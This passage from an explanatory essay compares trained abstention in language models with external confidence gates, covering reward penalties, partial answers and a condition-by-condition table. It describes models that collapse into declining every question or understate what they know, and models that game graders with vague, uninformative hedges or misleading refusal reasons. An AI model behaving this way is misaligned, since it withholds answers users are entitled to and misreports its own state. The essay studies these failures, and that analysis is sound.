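A model trained to abstain writes "I don't know" itself, so the words come from the same system that would have given the answer. But it writes them because similar replies earned more reward in training than errors did. On a sceptical view, the phrase is therefore only a way to score well and not a report about the model.

A model that learned to say "I don't know" because it was rewarded for it may still be describing its ignorance accurately. Children also learn to say it partly because adults approve, and it can still be true when they say it. How a model learned the phrase is therefore a less useful test than whether its use of the phrase depends on the condition described, as Gemma's refusals depended on its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues had not trained Gemma to abstain, so repeating their experiment on a model trained with a three-way reward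 would show whether abstention still depends on confidence after that training.

Training can break it, as the collapsed model shows. A large penalty causes a milder version of the problem even when training works as intended. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is about 0.91, so a model that is 85% sure should decline. If "I don't know" is the only refusal that earns the reward, training teaches the model to understate what it knows.

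Developers could avoid this by rewarding more accurate wording. They could accept "I'm not confident enough to answer" as the standard refusal when penalties are high. For questions with a known defect, such as those in AbstentionBench, they could give full credit only to replies that identify the defect. A model might still learn which reason fits each type of question without detecting the defect itself.

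### Passing on partial knowledge

A justified refusal can still leave out something useful. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. "I don't know" would count as an abstention, but a better reply would explain that the dose is 5 mg multiplied by the weight in kilograms, and ask what the dog weighs. The paper's definition of abstention includes such partial answers, though they earn no extra credit in the main score.

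A model with partial knowledge can also give a less precise answer. In the earlier example of ten samples for the Tartu question, six gave 1876, three gave 1877 and one gave 1889. If those shares were accurate probabilities, no single year would pass a threshold of 0.75, but "1876 or 1877" and "the 1870s" would each have a 90% chance of being right. A gate that checked broader answers before declining could release one of these. A trained model could also give one if its grader gave credit for broader answers.

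The danger is again that a model learns to be as vague as its grader allows. An answer such as "between 1800 and 2000" is almost certainly correct but is of little use. Users may also drop the qualification and repeat "probably 1876" as "1876". A reply can look like a hedged, partial answer but contain no real information, as ChatGPT's reply about PGGB did.

Graders can discourage vagueness by giving more credit to narrower answers, so that "1876 or 1877" earns more than "the nineteenth century". Harmful misreadings are harder to prevent, and this condition must be set aside when a rough answer would be worse than none. If a user asks how many people an elevator can carry, the system should not give a best guess that might be too high, but a figure it has good reason to think is safe could still help. The system should therefore share what it knows when the user can act on it safely, and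 say which part is uncertain.

### How the two routes meet the conditions

Neither route meets all five conditions automatically. An operator can correct a gate's misleading message by changing a line of text, while a trained model may need further training with new rewards before it gives accurate reasons. But a trained model can ask for a missing detail or correct a false premise in its own reply, which a simple cutoff can't do.

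| Condition | External gate | Trained abstention |
|---|---|---|
| It declines when the answer is likely to be wrong | Depends on the score; the operator can check every withheld answer | Depends on the training; checking requires making the model answer |
| It gives the answers it has | A strict cutoff withholds some right answers, but the system can still recover them | The model may decline questions it can answer, and in a collapse it declines all of them |
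| It takes the stakes into account | The operator can move the cutoff, but the score must be calibrated | Separate models can suit different penalties; one model often responds weakly to a stated penalty |
| It gives the real reason | "I don't know" can mislead; "answer withheld, low confidence" is accurate if the score is low | The model can name different reasons, but the usual rewards don't check them |
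| It passes on partial knowledge | A simple cutoff drops the whole answer; testing broader answers would help | Possible if the grader rewards useful partial answers without rewarding vagueness |
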